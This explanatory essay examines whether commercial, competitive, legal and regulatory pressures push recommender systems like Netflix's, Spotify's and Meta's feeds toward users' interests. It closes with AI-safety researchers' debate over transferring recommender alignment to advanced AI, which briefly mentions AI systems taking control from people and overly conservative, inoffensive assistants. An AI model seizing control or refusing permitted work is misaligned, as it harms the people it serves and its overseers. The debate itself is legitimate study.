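Netflix recommends titles to people who might have watched them anyway, so counting plays from the homepage would exaggerate the system's value. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to separate the two. They used 35 days of data from early 2025 on about two million US users and 7,000 titles. In their model, each person chooses one title a day, or none, according to

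appeal of a title = fit with the person's tastes + bonus if recommended + chance

The researchers could estimate the bonus because Netflix's system varies some of its recommendations at random to learn. To check their model, they ran a five-week experiment that promoted different categories of title to eight groups of about a million users each. The predicted changes in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes.

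They then simulated simpler recommenders. Engagement here means the chance that someone watches anything on a given day, and concentration rises when a few titles account for more of the viewing.

| Replacement for the current system | Engagement | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, Netflix's approach ten years earlier | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
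| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Good personalisation is clearly valuable to a subscription firm, but Zielnicki and colleagues decline to say whether it is equally valuable to subscribers. They expect higher retention to reflect some benefit to consumers, but point out that different causes of retention could have different effects on welfare. A person may watch more because the homepage offered a film they love or because it made another episode hard to refuse, and the model treats both as the same bonus. All the researchers worked for Netflix, one as a paid contractor.

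An actual experiment gave a similar result. Netflix froze its recommender for one group of subscribers while another group received 60 days of improvements. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed 8.6 million people in the two groups. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%. The increase in viewing days is about 5% of the estimated loss from going back to matrix factorisation. Netflix estimates internally that this loss is comparable to one that Gomez-Uribe and Hunt valued at more than $1 billion, so two months of routine improvements may be worth $50 million or more.

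Subscribers also gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings, although the share of plays that received one fell slightly. People seem to have found more titles they liked and watched a few more marginal ones. Aridor and colleagues' main results do not include retention, the outcome a subscription firm is supposed to care about most.

### Spotify and the value of variety

Spotify has published observational evidence on retention. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) measured how similar each person's songs were to one another, and compared people with narrow and broad tastes who listened about equally often. They followed tens of millions of subscribers and tens of millions of users of the free version for a year from July 2018.

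| Group | Outcome | Narrow tastes | Broad tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active subscribers | Left within a year | 30 points above average | 5 points above average |
| Highly active subscribers | Left within a year | 3 points above average | 7 points below average |
| Most active free users | Moved to a paid plan | 3 points above average | 38 points above average |

These gaps are far larger than the effects in most A/B tests, but they are correlations. Someone who loves music may listen widely and keep paying for the same reason, in which case recommending more variety to everyone else would achieve little. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that people's algorithm-driven listening was less varied than the listening they chose themselves, and that people whose tastes broadened over the year had moved away from algorithmic playlists.

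In a one-week test on 540,000 free users, ranking songs by similarity to the listener's tastes instead of by popularity raised streams by 26% among people with narrow tastes and 10% among those with broad ones. A team that relied on such tests would keep making recommendations less varied. If variety does cause people to stay, Spotify would slowly lose subscribers, and the team would not notice the problem just because Spotify sells subscriptions.

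Spotify's recommender systems differ in how much they account for long-term listening. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a system that scores an item by combining the chance of a brief first listen with a forecast of how strongly the item will form a lasting habit. But the system in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025), which Spotify deployed in March 2025 to balance music and podcasts, learns from short-term engagement, and the paper leaves long-term satisfaction for future work.

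The subscription and advertising models are also merging. Spotify has long offered a free version with advertisements, and Netflix has sold a cheaper plan with advertisements since November 2022. When people on these plans spend an extra hour on the service, the company can again earn advertising revenue from it. A firm with both free and paid versions can also profit from making the free one worse, since annoyed users may pay to avoid it, as some Pandora listeners did when they heard more advertisements.

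### Can a better rival win?

A recommender that serves its users badly may keep them, whereas a firm in a simple market would lose them. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) examines how this can happen when recommenders need data from users to work well. Suppose a good algorithm is worth 10 to each user if it learns from everybody's data, but 6 if it learns from one person's. A worse algorithm with everybody's data is worth 7. If everybody already uses the platform with the worse algorithm, anyone who switches alone drops from 7 to 6, so nobody switches.

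Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that users in such a market can end up anywhere between the best that one person could get alone (6 in this example) and the best that all could get together (10). Making the platforms share data does not fully solve the problem, because somebody has to try unfamiliar items for the system to learn about them, and each user would prefer a platform where other people do this.

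An AI agent that compared several platforms for its user would make switching easier. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models this arrangement and finds that it may not help, because platforms can describe their items misleadingly and the agent can check only the items its user consumes. Under some conditions on what platforms offer and how they describe it, however, users are guaranteed to do better on average than with their original platform alone.

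A firm that adopts a gentler feed before its competitors can also lose business to them. In the experiment described earlier, people spent more time on other sites when researchers hid toxic posts. Suppose two platforms could each adopt such a feed, with the following invented effects on annual profit.

| | Rival keeps its feed | Rival adopts a gentler feed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its feed | 0 | +$40 million |
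| Firm adopts a gentler feed | −$30 million | +$20 million |

Both firms would gain $20 million if they changed their feeds together, because fewer people would quit social media. But each earns more by keeping its current feed, whatever the other does. A monopolist that owned both platforms would make the change.

Competition from an addictive rival can sometimes make a platform's feed less cluttered. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) models a competitor that switches to content that lengthens sessions but puts people off coming back. Instagram, the paper's example, may respond by showing fewer advertisements, giving up profit to win more of its users' time. It would still be competing for engagement.

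The most optimistic result comes from a simulation in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022). A thousand simulated people play a game in which they can cooperate with their contacts or exploit them, and recommenders suggest new contacts. An "aligned" recommender suggests people who cooperate. The stand-in for an engagement maximiser suggests people at random because, of the simple rules tested, that one generated the most requests for new contacts. People sometimes switch to a contact's recommender, and are more likely to do so if that contact is doing well.

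When 90% of people started with the engagement maximiser and 10% with the aligned recommender, the aligned one ended up with about 56% of users, averaged over 30 runs. About 47% of people finished as cooperators, compared with 6% when everyone used the engagement maximiser. But the simulation leaves out much of what protects real platforms from competition. In the simulation, people can tell which recommender's users are doing better, and they can switch without losing their contacts. Each recommender also suggests only its own users, so the benefits of a good one go largely to the people who chose it. The paper itself suggests that a recommender that could learn might treat users well until it dominated and then exploit them.

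### Paying for everyone to leave

On a real social network, leaving also means losing touch with the people who stay. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured how much this matters in experiments with more than 1,000 US college students. They first asked active users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much users would need if the other participating students at their university were also being paid to leave. Finally, they asked how much users would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants, including themselves, deactivate together. The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, so the choices could have real consequences.

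| Average for active users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others are leaving | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all to leave together | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for all to leave together | 60% | 46% |

The figures fit together through a simple identity:

value of using the platform, given that others do = value of the platform's existence − value of being a non-user while others use it

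For TikTok, $55 = −$24 − (−$79). On average, these students behaved as if being the only one without TikTok would cost them $79 over four weeks. TikTok's existence makes them $24 worse off, but leaving on their own would make them even worse off. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying.

The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, where being a non-user matters less, to check whether the results merely reflected students' dislike of technology companies or of seeing other people on their phones. People placed a large positive value on the map apps' existence. However, only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students may depend on these networks more than older users do. The amounts are therefore better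 evidence that such traps exist than of what the average user would pay.

The result undermines the idea that charging users would align a social network with their interests. A version of TikTok that charged these students $20 a month would retain most of them, even though many would pay to be rid of it. Retention is probably a better guide to value at Netflix, since someone who cancels loses the programmes but can still see their friends.

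In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out that this kind of trap also lets a company raise demand by making life worse for people who do not use its product, for example through features that widen the divide between account holders and everyone else.

### Advertisers as paying critics

Advertising can also push a platform towards safer content, even when users' own behaviour would not reward the change. Companies do not want their brands to appear beside hate speech or pornography, and the industry calls preventing this "brand safety". Suppose a platform sells $4 billion of advertising a year, and demoting such material would reduce visits by 0.1%, losing it about $4 million in revenue. If the material would otherwise drive away a tenth of its advertising, worth $400 million, demoting it would protect a hundred times as much revenue as it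 loses.

Twitter became the best-known test of this pressure after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. He dismissed much of the staff, including many who worked on moderation, and restored many banned accounts. Large advertisers paused their spending, and in July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Twitter had sold about $4.5 billion of advertising in 2021, so the loss was roughly $2 billion a year. IBM, Apple and Disney were among the companies that stopped advertising in November 2023, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and a campaign group reported that advertisements had appeared next to pro-Nazi content.

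The case shows that a loss of this size does not necessarily force an owner to change course. Musk told the departing companies, in obscene terms, not to come back. The case does not isolate the effect of the feed, however, because advertisers were also reacting to Musk's own posts and to a paid verification scheme that let impostors pose as brands.

In 2023 X also expanded the tools that let advertisers keep their ads away from particular words and types of post, a cheaper response than cleaning up the feed. If these tools work, they protect advertisers' brands but leave hateful posts where users will see them.

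Some advertisers later returned. The research firm Emarketer forecast in 2025 that X's advertising revenue would grow that year for the first time since the takeover, to about half its 2021 level. The advertisers' return is weak evidence that the content had improved, because X had meanwhile sued companies it accused of an illegal boycott and Musk had gained influence in Washington. Advertisers have less power over X than they did before. Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026, so advertising on X is now a much smaller part of its owner's income.

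Pressure from advertisers depends on how much a platform needs its largest customers. More than 1,000 companies joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech in July 2020, but Facebook had millions of small advertisers, and its revenue for that quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier.

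## Do courts and regulators make harmful design expensive?

Advertisers may leave a platform if its feed embarrasses their brands, but they have little reason to leave if the feed keeps a 14-year-old awake. Parents, schools and clinics deal with the consequences but usually can't charge the platform for them. Courts can make the platform pay, and regulators can fine it. In 2026 Meta lost two US trials over how it had built and described its apps, then agreed to pay states up to about $18 billion.

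### What a threat of liability costs a firm

A firm that keeps a profitable but harmful feature risks having to pay for the harm later. In today's money, the expected payment is

expected penalty = p × L / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here p is the chance that the firm has to pay, and L is how much more it would pay than if it had removed the feature. The payment comes after t years, and r is the yearly return the firm could earn on the money in the meantime. For a firm that earns 10% a year, a 20% chance of paying $100 million in five years has an expected cost of about $12 million in today's money. If the feature earns more than that, keeping it is profitable.

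L includes only the part of a penalty that the firm could have avoided by changing the feature. A flat charge for having teenage users would be expensive, but the firm would owe the same amount whether its feed was compulsive or restful, so the charge would give it no financial reason to change the feed.

### Suing over design instead of speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, broadly protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs have avoided this protection by suing over the product's design. On this theory, a notification that wakes a teenager at 3 a.m. does harm regardless of what the post says, so the harm comes from the firm's own conduct. The highest court in Massachusetts ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 does not automatically shield companies from such claims, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell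 Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026).

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for $6 million because their "addictive" design had contributed to a 20-year-old's declining mental health, EdSource reports. Her case was a bellwether, a trial that helps both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. The sum is trivial for either company, but a thousand such awards would total $6 billion. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, and Google has said it will too, arguing that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. Jury selection for a second trial, against Meta and Snap, began in October.

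School districts want money for counselling and other services. The district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, sought more than $60 million for a 15-year programme before it settled with Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). EdSource puts the settlement at $27 million. If the remaining 1,200 or so districts each settled for the same amount, the four firms would pay about $32 billion in total. This estimate is unreliable because districts differ in size and in the strength of their evidence.

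### New Mexico's clean-up bill

New Mexico's case against Meta comes closest to putting a price on an externality. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in all. The state also argued that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, which Zweifel-Keegan describes in *A view from DC* as an unreasonable interference with a public right. Courts have used the same doctrine against polluters and makers of lead paint.

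Judge Bryan Biedscheid agreed in August and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a factory, arguing that a court may stop its emissions but not close it. PPC Land reports that Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, advertisements and other content as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as its pollution.

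The state's expert, Zachary Ward, used survey data to estimate how much of this harm social media had caused. He estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 has a mental health concern that they would not have without social media, and that these children make up about 21% of those with any such concern. Both estimates depend on how well Ward's method separates the effect of social media from other differences between children. Meta's expert criticised the analysis, but the judge did not think the criticism was enough to reject it.

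The judge then reduced the bill by cutting the state's 15-year plan to five years, excluding the cost of new hospitals, and making a further deduction because Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and others also contribute to the harm. The reduced bill is $113 million a year, or about $580 for each of the roughly 195,000 New Mexico teenagers who used Instagram in March 2024.

A rough calculation shows how likely this judgment would have had to be to change Meta's behaviour. An average of 180,000 teenagers in the state used Instagram each month from 2018 to 2024. If each earned Meta $300 a year, which is probably an overestimate, they brought in $54 million a year, or $378 million over the seven years. The full judgment, including the jury's penalty, is $942 million. The last two columns give the chance of having to pay at which Meta's expected payment would have equalled the revenue it would have given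 up.

| Revenue Meta would have given up | Amount, 2018–2024 | Break-even chance, full judgment | Break-even chance, one-third of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of revenue from these teenagers | $19 million | 2% | 6% |
| 20% | $76 million | 8% | 24% |
| All of it | $378 million | 40% | Over 100% |

The last column is more realistic, because much of the judgment concerns deceptive statements and child exploitation, and Meta would have owed that part even with a less compulsive feed. On these assumptions, even a modest chance of losing the case would have justified removing a feature that added 5% to teenagers' use in New Mexico. Accounting for the delay before payment would raise every break-even chance.

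It also covers only one small state. If other states had never sued, Meta would have had no reason to change the feature there. The judge's own measures apply only to children in New Mexico, and Education Week (2026) notes that Meta has no deadline for introducing them. Meta says it will appeal, and the order allows the five-year period to pause during the appeal.

### What the other states settled for

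Forty-seven states settled with Meta in August 2026, a week after a trial began in Oakland, California. Texas settled separately for about $1 billion. Tennessee, which had brought its own lawsuit, joined the larger settlement. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the federal judge approved the deal for the 29 states in the Oakland case. Meta did not admit wrongdoing, and individuals and school districts can still sue.

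According to Meta (2026), the states will receive about $12.7 billion over ten years. Another $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and each paying a matching sum. The guaranteed payments average $1.27 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

The states accepted far less per resident than New Mexico won. California expects $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, or roughly $38 to $54 per resident, while New Mexico's judgment comes to about $450 per resident. A state that cared only about money would accept California's terms if it thought its chance of winning as much per resident as New Mexico, and keeping it on appeal, was below about one in ten. California also gained certainty and changes to the apps, so it may have thought its chances were better than that.

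Most of this money does little to discourage future harm, because Meta owes the guaranteed instalments whether or not teenagers sleep better next year. Meta has a reason to change because a court can enforce the settlement's rules and people who have not settled can still sue. But future lawsuits can affect how Meta designs its feed only if a better feed would reduce what it pays.

### Controls, and the ranking underneath

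The New Mexico order and the settlement mostly limit when and for how long teenagers can use the apps (PPC Land; Meta; California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

| Feature for under-18s | New Mexico order | Settlement with other states |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | At most 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit |
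| Use at night | No notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | The same, plus a block from midnight to 6 a.m. that a parent can lift |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |
| Autoplay | No change | Teenagers can turn it off |
| Personalised ranking | No change | Teenagers can choose a feed without it |

New Mexico had asked for changes to the recommendation algorithms. Biedscheid refused all of them, calling the proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He thought an order to change ranking would probably violate both Section 230 and the First Amendment, because ranking determines what content people see. Ranking is both a design choice and a choice about speech, so the theory that plaintiffs use to avoid Section 230 fits notifications better than recommendations.

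He also ordered no changes to infinite scroll or autoplay, although he accepted that such features are highly rewarding for adolescents. Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, quotes his view that industry-wide features need "legislative or executive branch action". Changing them on Meta's apps alone would put the company at a competitive disadvantage. This is the problem described earlier, where two platforms would both gain from a gentler feed but neither wants to move first.

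The settlement tries to deal with it by becoming stricter if rivals join. Meta's daily limit would fall to one hour per app, and its night block would expand to cover 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. But YouTube and TikTok would each have to pay about $5.3 billion, which makes sense only if they expect to lose more than that in court or gain something else from the deal. Meta has publicly urged both to join. Julie Scelfo of Mothers Against Media Addiction, quoted in Gioino (2026), *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, suspects that Meta's motive is market share.

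A hard two-hour daily limit weakens Meta's incentive to hook the heaviest teenage users, because once they reach the limit, a more compelling video brings Meta no more viewing time that day. If a teenager usually stops after 50 minutes, Meta still gains as much as before by keeping them longer, so the limit does little to improve the first two hours. Meta could also show more advertisements within those two hours.

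The optional feed is the only part of the settlement that directly changes ranking. How much it reduces use depends mainly on how many teenagers have it. In the 2020 experiment described earlier, people who received a chronological feed spent 10% less time on Instagram. If teenagers responded the same way, their total use would fall roughly as follows.

| Share of teenagers using the feed | Basis for the share | Fall in total time |
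|---|---|---|
| 1% | Vendrov's guess about who touches such switches | 0.1% |
| 20% | Share of people in a survey who said they would switch recommendations off | 2% |
| 90% | The feed is the default, and one in ten switches back | 9% |

The survey covered more than 6,000 people in six countries in 2025, and people often don't do what they say they would. Meta will remind teenagers of the option, and parents can require it. The child safety group Fairplay told Fortune it was disappointed that the settlement leaves recommendations on by default.

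Even a large fall in time spent would not show that the non-personalised feed was better, because turning off personalisation also removes posts that people value. To reduce compulsive use without losing those posts, a court or regulator would have to ask for a personalised feed with a different objective, then check whether teenagers preferred it.

Meta gives no estimate of how much any of the new measures will reduce use. It told investors that, apart from a legal charge of about $10 billion, its July financial forecasts were unchanged. But those forecasts are probably a poor guide to the long-run cost, because many of the changes will take four to six months to introduce.

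### Are the new controls just for show?

Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that child safety experts and some former employees have long dismissed Meta's safety features as mostly for show. Fairplay doubts that prompts to take a break will work. TikTok's one-hour prompt barely reduced teenagers' use, which supports that doubt. But teenagers could dismiss that prompt themselves, whereas they need a parent's permission to lift Meta's limit, so the two tools could have very different effects.

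In her interview with the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, the former Meta researcher Anneke Buffone says that parental controls are complicated and unreliable, and that they shift responsibility to parents. She says she does not have 45 minutes a day to monitor her children's apps, and doubts that most other parents do. All of Meta's limits also depend on knowing who is under 18. Gioino mentions children who have fooled age-estimation software by drawing facial hair on their faces.

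An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance every year for five years and report to the states. These reviews should catch a limit that Meta never switches on. It is harder to catch a limit that works as specified but does nothing for teenagers' sleep, because that requires comparing teenagers who have the limit with similar teenagers who don't. Before every teenager has the limits, Meta could make this comparison possible with little extra effort by introducing them in different states at different times, in random order.

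### Europe goes after the recommender

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a more direct approach by requiring platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to children and to people's mental well-being. Platforms must take reasonable steps to reduce these risks, which can include changing their recommenders. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce these duties without suing over each injury.

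In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission wanted changes to the basic design, including the recommender. TikTok called the findings false and meritless and said it would challenge them.

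In November the Commission went further on recommendations. Holt (2026), in *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*, reports that it wants TikTok to change how its For You page works, to help protect users' mental health. A "rabbit hole" is a feed that responds to interest in one kind of post by showing more and more of the same. Two hundred sad videos in an evening might harm a teenager who feels low, even if one would not. Removing illegal posts would not solve this problem, because none of the videos need break a rule.

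Meta faces a similar case. PPC Land reports that in July 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram, including their recommenders. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue. A preliminary finding carries no fine, and Meta can reply, offer changes or later go to court.

The Act also allows a penalty of up to 5% of a firm's average daily turnover for each day it delays complying with certain orders. At Meta's 2025 turnover, this would cost the company up to $27.5 million a day, or $10 billion over a full year. A daily penalty suits the problem better than a single fine because a harmful feature earns money every day, and the penalty stops when the firm removes it.

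The maximum fine can be a poor guide to what a firm expects to pay. The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, imposed on X in December 2025, was €120 million, and it concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not ranking. If Meta expected a one-in-ten chance of a $500 million fine over a recommender feature, the expected cost would be $50 million. Meta would keep the feature if it were worth more than that, unless the company also expected daily penalties or an order it could not avoid.

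### Laws about the feed itself

A 2024 California law bars platforms from showing minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent, and New York passed a similar law that year. Meta challenged the California law in federal court in November 2025. On 5 August 2026, according to PPC Land, a federal judge in California found that algorithmic feeds served to minors are not protected speech. The next day, Judge Biedscheid took nearly the opposite view when he refused to order changes to ranking. Until higher courts settle the question, a firm can reasonably doubt that it will ever have to obey such laws.

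Australia's "my feed, my way" proposal would require platforms to let people of any age opt out of the personalised feed and see posts from friends, family and pages they follow instead. Lisa Harrison, a media lecturer at Flinders University, told AFP in eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) that the government had given people a switch, but "whether anyone flips it is another matter". She also said that users who opt out may find the new feed quieter. The switch could still put some commercial pressure on a platform if people left the personalised feed whenever it got worse, because their choices would give the firm information that clicks don't.

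The plan also makes platforms responsible for protecting under-18s from, for example, content that encourages eating disorders. This gives platforms a reason to change the personalised feed even for people who never use the switch.

Age bans, by contrast, give platforms no reason to build a better feed for children below the age limit, because a platform that obeys the ban earns nothing from them. Australia has barred under-16s from major platforms since December 2025, and France approved a ban for under-15s in July 2026. If many children get round these bans, they will use a service that treats them as adults.

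### Speech and privacy

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that Meta's settlement restricts young people's ability to speak, find information and form communities. It also warns, in a statement that CyberInsider reproduces, that checking ages means collecting more personal information from everyone, including adults. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, welcomes more choice for families but worries that the settlement limits all children regardless of their needs.

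These objections apply more strongly to time limits than to changes in ranking. A two-hour limit blocks a support group as readily as celebrity gossip, although private messages are exempt. A feed that stopped amplifying compulsive material could leave both available. But judges who treat ranking as the platform's own speech may be less willing to order changes to it than to limit teenagers' access, so constitutional protection for the platform can lead to remedies that restrict its users more.

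A government with power over ranking could also misuse it. If officials can order a platform to demote posts that upset teenagers, a later government might label news of a protest upsetting and have it demoted. A rule about how a feed responds to signs of compulsive use would be safer than one about which subjects it may show. But a rabbit hole of depressing videos is hard to define without mentioning its subject, so the European cases may test whether the two kinds of rule can be kept separate.

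### The risk of studying harm

Meta's own research helped prove the case against it in New Mexico. The evidence included an internal presentation from August 2022, which found that 18.3% of weekly teenage Instagram users showed behaviour associated with problematic use. Another document linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. A firm that had never studied these questions would have had less evidence to hand over.

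Suppose losing a lawsuit would cost a firm $1 billion. The firm has a 10% chance of losing if it has never studied the alleged harm. If it finds serious harm and fixes it, the chance falls to 5%, but if it finds the harm and does nothing, the chance rises to 30%.

| What the firm does | Chance of losing | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does not study the harm | 10% | $100 million |
| Finds harm and fixes it | 5% | $50 million |
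| Finds harm and does nothing | 30% | $300 million |

Research that finds harm saves the company $50 million if managers act on it and costs an extra $200 million if they don't. If we ignore the cost of the research and the fix, the research pays only if managers are at least 80% likely to act. Where a revenue or usage guardrail makes the fix unlikely, lawyers have a good reason to advise against doing the research.

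This could partly explain why critical questions became harder to ask at Meta after the 2021 leak, as Buffone described. But fear of further leaks and bad publicity would have the same effect, so we can't tell from her account how much legal risk contributed.

The law can reduce firms' incentive to stay ignorant of the harm they cause. Zweifel-Keegan points out that New Mexico's public nuisance statute requires the defendant to know about the harm, but the older common-law version does not. The judge found Meta liable under both. If firms have to pay for harm whether or not they knew about it, ignorance protects them less, and research that leads to a cheap fix becomes more valuable. The European duty to assess risks has a similar effect, provided the Commission punishes firms that assess them badly.

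The settlement gives the auditor access to company data, systems and staff, except for legally privileged material, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice. The exception gives a firm a reason to involve its lawyers in sensitive research from the start, though doing so does not automatically make the results privileged. Law360 reports that, at the hearing where she approved the deal, the judge raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege.

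Meta will also share data with a new independent research foundation, but only from users who consent. Teenagers who consent may differ from those who don't, and records of what people did on Instagram cannot show what they would have done with a different ranking. To learn that, the foundation would need Meta to run experiments for it.

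## Does commercial pressure pay for the safety of more capable AI?

In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that its chatbot, ChatGPT, harms minors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that they modeled the suit on New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta. Lawyers can evidently reuse an argument about feeds against a chatbot. AI safety researchers have disagreed for years about whether engineers can likewise reuse work on aligning recommenders to help make much more capable AI safe. They also disagree about whether firms would pay for that work anyway.

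### How much carries over from recommenders?

Vendrov and Nixon guessed in 2019 that solving recommender alignment would solve 1–10% of the alignment problem for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). They could also imagine the figure being 0.1% or 90%.

Their case rests on technical problems that recommenders share with more capable AI. Both have to withstand manipulation, which recommenders already face from intelligence agencies and businesses that game search results. Both have to learn what people want from ordinary language, make good use of scarce human feedback, and explain their choices. Recommenders also have billions of users, so researchers can find out quickly whether an idea works.

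Vendrov and Nixon then converted the guess into a reduction in risk. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had estimated that doubling the roughly $10 million a year then spent on AI safety would cut the risk from AI by about 1%. They took 1–10% of that:

1% × (1% to 10%) = 0.01% to 0.1%

This figure is hard to reconcile with the original guess that recommender work would solve 1–10% of the problem. If the risk fell in proportion, it would fall by 1–10%, a hundred times as much. The smaller figure instead treats the work as worth 1–10% of a doubling in the field's effort. Vendrov added a note expressing very low confidence that the numbers meant anything, and they are weak evidence about where to spend money.

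Some methods have since moved from language models to recommenders, the opposite of the direction Vendrov and Nixon expected. Kuaishou's satisfaction model, described earlier, adapted a method for training language models, and Netflix built its newer ranker on a language model. These cases show that the two fields overlap technically, but they don't suggest that recommenders were the best place to start.

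Vendrov and Nixon also thought success could cause harm. People who had come to trust their feeds might hand more decisions to AI, even if the methods behind those feeds stopped working on more capable systems. The ability to reduce anger in a feed would also let a firm increase it. A partly aligned recommender might suppress justified anger, for instance about a genocide, because it had learned that users dislike feeling angry.

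### Will industry do this work anyway?

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2020 that companies would fund much of this research without any help. He distinguishes alignment, getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants, from existential safety, preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He scored ten research areas, five of which matter most here, on how much they help existential safety and how neglected they were or would be. He called the scores entirely subjective.

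| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (working out what people want) | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Interpretability (understanding a model's reasoning) | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Preference learning scores so low partly because advertisers have always needed it. Critch expects companies to use it mainly to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and get them to click on ads. He also thinks progress in alignment lets firms deploy powerful systems sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. On this view, one more researcher in the area adds little and may do harm.

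Critch argues in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) that making an AI system do what its customer wants will not be neglected, "because of how profitable it is". Interpretability was not yet profitable in 2020, but he expected it to become so within about ten years, once engineers' poor understanding of their own systems began to delay new products. He hoped that commercial incentives would then extend to fairness and accountability.

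Critch thinks that work that is both hard and unprofitable stays neglected, especially where nobody is clearly responsible for a failure. He compares this to an American patient who gets a huge bill because the doctor's office, the call centre and the insurer each left the authorisation to somebody else, though none of them wanted that outcome. He thinks AI is most likely to cause extinction in a similar way, through many firms' systems interacting badly while each does what its owner wants.

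Critch's forecast about funding has held up well. Developers of commercial assistants rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference learning that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. But if companies model consumers "just well enough" to sell to them, as he also expects, research on what people would want on reflection, which is the part that matters, could remain underfunded.

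The claim that alignment work speeds up deployment is harder to test. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, guesses that his contribution brought powerful AI closer by only a few days, since others would soon have done the same work. Critics reply that the method made ChatGPT a success, and that ChatGPT then drew billions of dollars into AI. These claims could both be true if the method was commercially important but would soon have been developed anyway. In that case, the researchers who developed it early sped up the arrival of powerful AI by less than the method's eventual importance suggests.

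### Are near-term applications a different problem?

Christiano distinguishes alignment from its near-term applications. He sees value in trying alignment techniques on existing products, because this grounds the research in experiments and may help avoid much worse failures later, such as AI systems taking control from people. But he worries that companies will use the techniques to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", and that people who find these systems annoying will turn against alignment as a whole.

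Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, accepts this worry but thinks the separation does more damage than the confusion. He argues that engineers would have to get much better at distinguishing what people truly want from what they seem to want in order to make recommenders good for people, and he finds it incredibly hard to imagine that such progress would be useless later. He adds that laws against today's harms would give regulators practice and create obstacles for risky systems. He also thinks safety researchers have made needless enemies by dismissing people who work on present-day problems. One commenter objected that the engineers who build advanced AI regard many of those people as scolds, so an alliance with them could lose as much goodwill as it gained.

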